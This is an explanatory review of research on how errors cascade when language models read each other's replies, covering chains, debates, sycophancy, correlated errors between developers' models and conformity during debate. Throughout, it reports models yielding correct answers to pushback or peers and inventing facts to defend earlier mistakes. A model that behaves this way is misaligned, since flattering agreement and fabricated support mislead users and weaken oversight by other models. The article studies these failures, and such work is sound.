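# Contradictions and error cascades in conversations between differently trained language models

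## What happens when one language model answers another?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. It computes these probabilities from its context, which includes standing instructions, the question, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the reply so far. A model M therefore draws its reply y from a distribution P(y | x), where x is the context before the reply begins. Text from another model enters x as tokens, just as text from a person does.

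Software now often places one model's output in another model's context. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for checkable messages between agents (models with tools and some freedom to act in steps), gives some typical cases: one agent plans a program and another writes the code, a customer service agent requests a refund from a payments agent, and a writing agent works from a research agent's findings. The models may come from different developers. All of them make mistakes, including the fluent but unfounded statements that researchers call hallucinations, and the next model may correct a mistake, drop it, repeat it or build on it.

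How a model handles such a mistake depends partly on its training regime, meaning the data, objectives and feedback that its developer used. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would produce errors even if the corpus contained none. Developers then tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers. Next, preference tuning makes the model more likely to give replies that raters prefer. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization, raises the probability of a chosen reply relative to a rejected one and penalises large departures from the starting model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming and is rewarded for each answer that passes an automatic check. Sinha, Arun and colleagues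 (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe this as a recent shift, since developers could previously post-train only on human demonstrations. These stages can have conflicting effects. Pretraining favours a likely continuation of whatever is in the context, right or wrong, and preference data probably encourages sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of the facts.

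### How a reply enters another model's context

Chat models receive their context as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles: system for standing instructions, user for outside input, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for the results of tool calls. None of these is specifically for another model's output, so the developer has to pick one. Usually the other model's reply arrives as a user message, as a tool result or as a passage inside a longer prompt. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) found that models accepted false information more readily under the user label than under the assistant label.

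When one language model answers another, it often receives little more than the wording of the other's message. A model that gave two dates similar probabilities and a model that strongly favored one can send the same four digits. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shaky decision takes on a clean form, such as a complete tool call or a neatly filled field, and the next component trusts it too much. It is mainly a position paper, but in its small tests an added uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model tried. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a similar loss in a system that interviews a sender, extracts the content and then answers the recipient's questions. Each step lost or distorted information, and the final answers presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.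 Designers tolerate this partly to keep inputs short. *LProp* (2026) notes that a compact handoff loses the details of the doubt, while a detailed one lengthens the input.

Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardize how programs format, address and transport messages, but a correctly formatted message can still contain a false claim. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), agent systems often record sources or tool calls but do little to show how those records support each claim, or to track a claim from one agent to the next.

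Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what such a record changes. They took claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through five calls to small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each call instructed the model to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, although nothing in the set-up verified the claims. In one version the model received only the previous text; in the other it also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. When the same model handled all five calls, 63% of the final texts still matched the original claim in meaning without the record, and 97% did with it. The record made the copying more faithful, and although the claims remained unsupported, a later reader could usually see that they were.

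### Chains, debates and open conversations

In a chain, each model writes a reply after reading the task and one or more earlier replies. Chains differ in how many earlier replies each model receives. The fifth call in Cao and Dou's text-only chain receives only the fourth call's summary. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), every model receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. If each model receives only the previous reply, a correction at the second step keeps the wrong version from reaching later models, but any source the second model leaves out is lost too. The wrong version stays in the context beside its correction when models receive all earlier replies, and each later model has to follow one or the other.

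In a debate, several models answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and may revise their own, often over several rounds. Only the first-round answers are independent. After that, a model may change its answer because another model gave a better argument or simply because most of the others disagreed with it, and the final vote looks the same in both cases.

In an open conversation, two or more models take turns, with no fixed question and often no natural end. They all work from the same growing transcript, except that each model's copy labels its own turns "assistant" and the other models' turns "user". Each model therefore responds to another chatbot in the role that a human user normally fills. Unless someone adds a checker, there is no answer key to settle disputes.

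### One wrong date over four turns

Suppose a town opened a bridge in 1887 and replaced it in 1931. Model A writes a short history that gives the opening date as 1878. Model B, asked how long the bridge stood, reads A's history and calculates 53 years instead of 44. Model C, asked to explain why the bridge lasted so long, writes that the engineers used more iron than they needed and that traffic stayed light. When a user then asks A whether 1878 is right, A says it is and cites C's account of the bridge's 53 years as confirmation.

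B's mistake is hard to catch because its subtraction is correct. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a factuality error, which contradicts external facts, from a faithfulness error, which contradicts or lacks support in the material the model received. B makes only a factuality error, so a checker that compares its reply with its input finds nothing wrong. The paper also counts a reply as adopting a false claim if it either asserts the claim or draws a conclusion that would fail if the claim were removed from the context. B's answer of "53 years" adopts the claim in the second way, because it depends on the 1878 date without mentioning it.

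At the second turn, B could have corrected the error by giving the correct date, 1887. It could have left out the date by writing that the bridge "served the town for decades", which would have stopped the error from spreading without correcting it. It could also have repeated 1878 without adding anything, leaving the error unchanged. Jamshidi and colleagues add that a later model can soften a claim, as B would have done by writing "around 1880".

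B instead turned the error into a derived claim, which is harder to clean up because anyone who later fixes the date must also find the 53 years and the story about the iron. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) traces this kind of change through a four-stage pipeline, where an error begins as a raw figure that a checker can compare with a reference value and ends inside an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points over the four stages. In the last turn of the bridge example, the confirmation is also circular. A ends up citing itself, because C's only source was B and B's only source was A.

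A's date is an error whether or not anyone answers. A contradiction is a pair of claims that cannot both be true, and the four turns contain none, because 1878, 1931 and 53 are consistent. One would have appeared only if B had written 1887, and it would have shown that one of the two dates was wrong, but not which. In an error cascade, one mistake causes others, as A's caused B's and C's. A cascade can happen without any contradiction. A contradiction might have stopped this one, but not if B had withdrawn the correct date after A insisted.

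### When one model compounds its own mistake

A single model can produce part of this pattern. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would commit to a wrong yes or no and then invent facts to justify it. In a separate session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its invented facts as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

In later experiments, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, had them keep a running sum, one word per turn, and then made a chosen share of the earlier sums in the history wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect after a clean history. Qwen3 models in thinking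 mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, kept a steady accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may train a model to focus on solving the task rather than continuing the context, and each turn starts without the reasoning from earlier turns.

It is unclear whether this protection extends beyond sums. *HalluHard* (2026) measured the share of a model's incorrect first-turn references that reappeared in later turns of conversations about research questions. The share ranged from 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. Thinking mode lowered GPT-5.2's share to 12.5%, but GPT-5's was higher with thinking (9.4%) than without (5.4%). These percentages are based on small counts, between 10 and 34 repeated references per model.

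Larger models seem to make fewer errors, but the errors they make cluster more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, compared claims that follow an unsupported claim with claims that follow a supported one in the same kind of long factual answer. In the Qwen3 family, claims that followed an unsupported one were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported themselves in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio rises largely because errors after supported claims become much rarer with size, so the title makes the result sound worse than it is. On one of the paper's test sets, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

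### What a second model could add, and what it could spoil

In all these cases the same model wrote both the error and the text that followed it, so anything new had to come from the model reconsidering what it had written. A differently trained model could contribute independent knowledge. If A's training data contained a misprint, a copy of A would probably write 1878 too, while a model from another developer might have been trained on the correct date. This advantage is smaller where the two models tend to err on the same questions.

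Some of the benefit of a second reader doesn't come from different training. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong intermediate claim from a model's own reasoning, showed the model an identical copy under another role label and told it to audit the work. Models then explicitly rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the label, the model and the task. The gain was significant in ten of twelve settings, each with 30 problems. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the wrong arithmetic steps in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% when they were labelled as a stored memory and only 3% when they were labelled as a calculator's result. The measure counts only explicit rejections, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. Still, if a trial compares a mixed team only with one model working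 alone, a gain that any fresh reader would have brought could be wrongly attributed to different training, so the trial also needs a team of copies of the same model for comparison.

Models sometimes trust a wrong answer already in the conversation instead of correcting it. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by 39% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by about as much when the wrong answer appeared in the model's own earlier turns. Three small open models lost 10 to 42% of their performance after one earlier mistake and 24 to 62% after five. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time by default. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues used short, checkable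 reasoning steps. But a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed this resistance, and a prompt that tells a writing agent to rely on the research agent's findings comes close to such an instruction.

How trustworthy a source appears also affects whether a model adopts its claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user and a separate source each endorsed a different wrong answer. Models that changed their answer sided with whichever one the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin, even against the user. A user's wrong claim also moved the answers about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would, which suggests that the models treat the claim partly as evidence and aren't just being polite. If the software had introduced C as the town's historian, A might have had even more reason to believe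 in 1878, although C never looked anything up.

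## How do differently trained models differ in their errors and habits?

A differently trained model helps only if it has a better answer and doesn't abandon it too easily. Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee either, because developers train on many of the same public web pages and use similar methods.

### Gaps and slants in the training text

Pretraining text covers some subjects extensively and others hardly at all. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions about many cultures, shows how models fail on subjects with little coverage. The most common failure was to get the region or topic roughly right but name a symbol better known worldwide. Eight representative models averaged 54.7 on widely shared or regional knowledge and 38.9 on more obscure institutional, historical and folk knowledge.

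Two models often have the same gaps, so neither can fill the other's. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested how four model families describe features of writing systems, such as their direction or whether the signs stand for sounds. The families wrongly attributed the same features, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. The paper concludes that web text is the cause, on the grounds that it is the only thing all four share. They probably share some tuning methods too, so this conclusion isn't certain.

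Differently trained models can also share a bias in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Human forecasters showed a similar pattern of errors before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have inherited the bias from human writing, but that comparison covers only five subject areas.

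### Readiness to agree

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by how often a wrong suggestion changes a right answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this rate mixes the influence of the suggestion with the firmness of the original answer. They measure firmness as a gap:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

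A suggestion's push is the amount by which it reduces the gap, and the model's answer can change only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, the gap is about 2.1. If the probabilities are 98% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3. The same push of 3 would change the answer in the first case but not in the second.

The researchers tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saved at successive training stages. Base models, which have only been pretrained, already followed claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim swayed them more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training largely kept this ranking and made the models much firmer. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, while every post-trained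 version gave it up more often than its base model did.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as the user's next turn, which is where another model's reply appears in an open conversation. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up about a quarter. All these answers were single letters without reasoning, so models may give up longer replies more or less often.

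Many researchers blame preference tuning for sycophancy, since raters tend to favor replies that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this bias could pass from the raters' comparisons into the learned reward and then into the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one form of preference tuning.) But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning. They ran three tests on successive training stages of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. After instruction tuning on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

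Preference tuning can still make a particular model sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophantic agreement more than doubled after tuning on data that contained no obvious sycophancy. The habit came from the model that had written the preferred answers. Two developers who used the same third model to write preferred answers might therefore give both of their models the same habit.

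The evidence on base models conflicts. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78% of the time, compared with 51 to 61% after instruction tuning, whereas Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept their answers. Yang and colleagues' test used a series of rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Base models may resist an objection that gives no reason and follow one that does.

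Stronger models also give in to pushback. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" A false counterclaim made them change 13 to 27.5% of their initially correct judgments to wrong ones, and the figure for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was 18%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations and found that under sustained pressure they either yielded or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive.

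These tests mostly imitate a human user. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) comes closer to an exchange between models. It gave models probability exercises along with a wrong answer and a justification for it. When the justification was a wrong solution that another model had produced, performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% in the two other conditions. Some of the best solvers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant. The wrong solution for each exercise came from the strongest model that had failed it, so these solutions were probably more plausible than the average model error.

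### Confidence and hedging

Post-training also makes models more confident than their accuracy warrants. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it multiplied the lead of a model's own answer over its runner-up by about two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the released versions gave their own answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0. A large lead makes it harder for either a bad suggestion or a valid correction to change a model's answer.

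Calibration error, a common measure for stated probabilities, is the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often the event happens. In Spiro's forecasts it was 0.08 for Claude Sonnet, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are older models, but the spread suggests that "70% likely" can mean different things coming from different models, and a model that reads the phrase has no direct way to tell which meaning applies.

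Readiness to refuse or hedge probably also comes mainly from the later training stages, where example answers and ratings show models when to decline. A hedged answer gives the next model fewer claims to adopt or contradict. One of Yang and colleagues' tests uses a score that includes avoidance of direct guidance, emotional validation and acceptance of the user's premise. This score rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after instruction tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was hedging.

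### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors have a correlation ρ, and p is each model's error rate, the joint rate is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

Suppose models A and B each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of questions. B is then wrong on 60% of the questions A gets wrong, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent, and can correct at most 40% of A's errors from its own knowledge.

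On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Over 100 such questions, the independent pair would contradict each other on 32 and agree on 68, including 4 where both are wrong. The correlated pair would contradict each other on only 16 and agree on 84, including 12 where both are wrong. The correlated pair would therefore look more reliable to someone who sees only how often the models agree, even though one in seven of its agreed answers is wrong, compared with one in seventeen for the independent pair.

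Errors that models share go unnoticed because they produce no contradiction. If A and B had both learned 1878 from the same misprint, B's agreement would have looked like confirmation. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that all models agree on the same wrong answer, because no method based only on agreement can detect these cases.

When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. If the 60% rate applied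 to the correlated pair above, the two models would give the same wrong answer in about 7 of their 12 joint errors, with no contradiction to reveal the mistake, and different wrong answers in the other 5.

### How independent are models from different developers?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent models:

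n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

The overlap is larger among some newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At an 8% error rate, the joint-error formula implies that any two of them share about 60% of their mistakes.

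Using differently trained models helps more than using copies of one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By the n_eff formula, two copies are worth about 1.05 independent estimators and two different models about 1.26.

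Two developers' models can look similar on one task and very different on another, so a correlation from one task is a poor guide to how the pair will behave on others. Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Forecasts exaggerate the overlap somewhat, because all forecasters who thought an event unlikely err in the same direction when it happens.

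*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models from different companies may share errors because they learn from overlapping public text, because some start from a common base or learn from another model's output, and because developers test them against the same benchmarks. A shared origin isn't always publicly known. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

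### Do more capable models err more alike?

Several studies suggest that they do. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for a shared company and, where known, a shared architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

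The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy, so κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to every option. If only the chosen answers were counted, the correlated pair above would score about 0.4 on four-option questions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

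Hossain and colleagues found the same contrast on their main dataset, where errors correlated at 0.44 among six frontier models and at 0.20 among five small open ones. The correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so their errors differ in large part because they make many more of them.

A serious objection is that two models will look correlated if both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, giving each question an estimated difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper.

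Their second experiment weakens the objection, though. When they applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations shrank to noise, then returned as the researchers added other companies' models. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so it can't distinguish a blind spot that every model shares from a hard question. An outside measure of difficulty avoids this problem. When Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of small open models, the correlation among frontier models barely changed on the main dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people. On his main dataset, it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. Questions that are hard for people or small models may not be hard for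 frontier models, so these results don't settle the issue, but difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain the overlap.

B fails to correct A's error whether the question is hard or the two models share a blind spot. The remedy depends on the cause, because a model with different training data might lack the blind spot but would still find the question hard. It's also unclear which training stage makes capable models alike. Goel and colleagues found this trend to be stronger in instruction-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues ran a direct test by giving three small models further reinforcement learning, and the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of the much heavier training that frontier models receive.

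Several models can make the same error while another model in the group has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Preference for similar answers

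A model that checks another's reply without an answer key relies on what it learned in training, so it will tend to accept errors it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine open models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong. The more a model's answers on multiple-choice versions of these questions resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it. The correlation averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate, though, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice versions against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

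Shared errors are enough to produce this preference, so no stage of training needs to teach it. Earlier studies found that models also favor their own text, and familiar wording may add to the effect. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In an exchange, a weaker model could reject a correction from a stronger one for the same reason.

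### How two habits can combine

In the earlier example, models A and B each err on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They contradict each other on 16 of 100 questions, and each is right on 8 of those. If A is confident and the agreeable B always gives way, the pair is right on 80 questions, the same as A alone. If the right model always prevailed, the pair would be right on 88. How closely real pairs follow this pattern is conjecture, because Yao and colleagues scripted the objections and no second model had to defend its answer.

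How two agreeable models would handle a contradiction is also conjecture. They may defer to each other regardless of which has the better evidence. If they answer in turn, the second may adopt whatever the first wrote. If they revise at the same time, each may adopt the other's answer, so they still disagree, with their positions swapped.

An error that two models both make confidently would be harder to notice, since neither has to persuade the other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models, answering difficult science questions separately, sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence. The sample was tiny, with only 12 shared wrong answers in one comparison, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

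In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models judged claims against fixed evidence. The larger Qwen model's errors resembled the Gemma model's more than those of the smaller Qwen model, so adding a second model family did not make the errors more independent. Pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one, in either order, did make the errors differ. Accuracy improved by 10 points in the set-up whose errors overlapped least with those of the single judge it replaced, and by 3 points in the set-up with the most overlap. The study covered only six set-ups and two judges, so this pattern is worth investigating but not yet established.

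## When two replies contradict each other, does the mistaken model give way?

If model B had contradicted A's date for the bridge, either model might have changed its answer, which researchers call a flip. In a wrong-to-correct flip, a model replaces a wrong answer with the right one after reading other replies, and a correct-to-wrong flip is the reverse. Mistaken models seem to change their answers somewhat more readily than correct ones, but a group that starts out mostly right can still end up with fewer right answers.

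### Why accuracy can fall when the mistaken change more often

Suppose a share a of the models in a group is right. In one round, a share c of the right models switches to a wrong answer, and a share w of the mistaken models switches to the right one. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)w − ac.

If 80 of 100 models start out right, and c = 0.1 of the right models and w = 0.3 of the mistaken ones change their answers, eight models go wrong and six correct themselves. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though a mistaken model was three times as likely to change as a right one. Accuracy stays the same only when w/c equals a/(1 − a), where a is the share of models that start out right. That ratio is 4 when 80% start out right and 19 when 95% do.

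If the rates stay constant, accuracy tends towards w/(w + c), which is 75% here. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance, so the group falls from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, then 76.1%. A group that started at 60% would rise to 66% after one round and continue towards 75%. The same rates therefore improve any group that starts below 75% and worsen any that starts above it. Real rates vary with the question and with how many other models agree, but the formula still works for any single round.

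The example also shows why a raw count of flips can mislead. Models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one eight times and from wrong to correct six times, yet those with the correct answer were less likely to switch.

### Debates that made answers worse

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models debate for two rounds. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some made up of copies of a single model. They ran five repetitions with 100 questions from each of CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For each group, they compared the majority vote on the first answers with the one after the debate.

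Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, by 0.8 to 8 points. It also lowered the accuracy of seven groups on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the smaller changes are within the standard errors, which are as large as about 4 points, so these counts are rough.

More models switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. These counts don't show that models gave in more easily when they were right, because GPT-4o-mini working alone was right on 93% of the GSM8K problems and so had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group agreed with it.

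Wynn and colleagues also tried giving the models an incentive to be right, an idea adapted from surveys, where people who are paid for correct answers show less partisan bias. They told each model that it would earn a payoff of 1 if its answer matched the true one and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise its total. The instruction did not significantly reduce the number of switches from correct to wrong answers, and in many cases the number rose.

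One likely reason is that the payoff gives a model no new information about which answer is right. If the model treats the other models' agreement as evidence, as models seem to do with a user's claims, it will adopt their answer even when it is optimizing only for the payoff.

### How many changes do the other replies cause?

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* had no condition to measure how often this happens. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added such a condition in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers had complete data for 1,040 of these, or 5,200 copy-question pairs.

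Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. It reconsidered alone, saw only the other copies' answers, or saw their answers with the full reasoning. The researchers count a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to one of the other copies' answers after seeing them.

Copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the other copies' positions and 51% when they saw the other copies' reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes after seeing positions, 55% came from copies that had also changed their answer when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same new one. Another 960 (39%) were conformity, of which 295 were harmful (right to wrong), 349 were corrections and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. Harmful conformity was therefore about 12% of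 the 2,436 changes, all of which someone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to the other copies.

The researchers checked each copy alone only once, so conformity is hard to distinguish from instability. On another test set, identical first-round calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22% of comparisons. The prompt "answer this question again" changed 9% of answers, and "reconsider this question" changed 17%. Two other models differed widely when they reconsidered alone on the MMLU-Pro questions that had divided their own copies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Seeing the other copies' positions lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 48%.

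The GPT-4o counts also illustrate how the flip formula works when most first answers are wrong. On the disputed questions, 36.9% of the first answers were right. When the copies reconsidered alone, they lost 23.6% of their right answers and corrected 22.2% of their wrong ones. Accuracy still rose, to 42.2%, because there were many more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose.

With full reasoning, it rose further, to 45.9%. But the group's majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

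All of these were copies of one model exchanging replies once. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) ran a similar comparison with seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged whether pieces of code were correct, then saw each other's verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning. In one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

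A second look without any peers reproduced about 80% of this jump, and seeing the peers' verdicts alone reproduced 91.5%. The excerpts and the rest of the full debate added only 4.3 points of unanimity. The jump is measured on the 291 of 600 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these were easier than the rest. Even so, differently trained models seem able to reach near-total agreement without much persuasion.

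### Does debate add anything to a vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason why gains and losses might cancel. They describe a model's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. If the right answer has weight α and all the answers together have weight S, the model gives the right answer with probability p = α/S. It then reads n replies, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every reply that chose it. If k of the replies are right, its new belief in the right answer is

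p′ = (α + k) / (S + n).

When the replies are right with the same average probability p, the expected value of k is np, so the expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

For example, suppose a model starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so that p = 0.6, and then reads five replies. If all five are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 0.73. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47. On average three are right, which leaves the belief at 9/15, or 0.6. A single debate can move the belief far from 0.6, but over many debates the corrections and the losses balance, so (1 − a)w equals ac in the flip formula.

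The theorem's proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers. It also assumes that the average belief behind the replies a model reads equals the model's own belief, which holds for copies of one model that all read each other. Most importantly, it counts every reply as one vote. A reply with a valid proof adds the same weight as a lucky guess, so the theorem leaves out the main way evidence could settle a contradiction.

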